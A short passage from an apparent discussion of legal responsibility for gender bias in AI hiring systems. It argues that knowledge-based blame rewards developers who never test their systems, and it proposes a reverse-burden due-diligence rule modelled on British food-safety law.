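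Another conflict is that if blame requires knowledge, a developer that never compares its system's results for men and women seems safer from blame than one that does and finds a gap. Blaming developers for what they should have found out removes part of this advantage, but outsiders may struggle to prove what a developer should have known.

*Legal and Moral Responsibility* describes a British rule under which a shopkeeper who sells unsafe food is guilty unless she proves that she took all reasonable precautions. A similar rule could help here by requiring the developer and the employer each to prove what checks they had made, once an applicant had shown a large gap between men and women. A company that had avoided testing would have no evidence to offer. Critics object that such rules undermine the presumption of innocence in criminal law, but the objection is weaker when only compensation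 is at stake and the companies hold nearly all the records.
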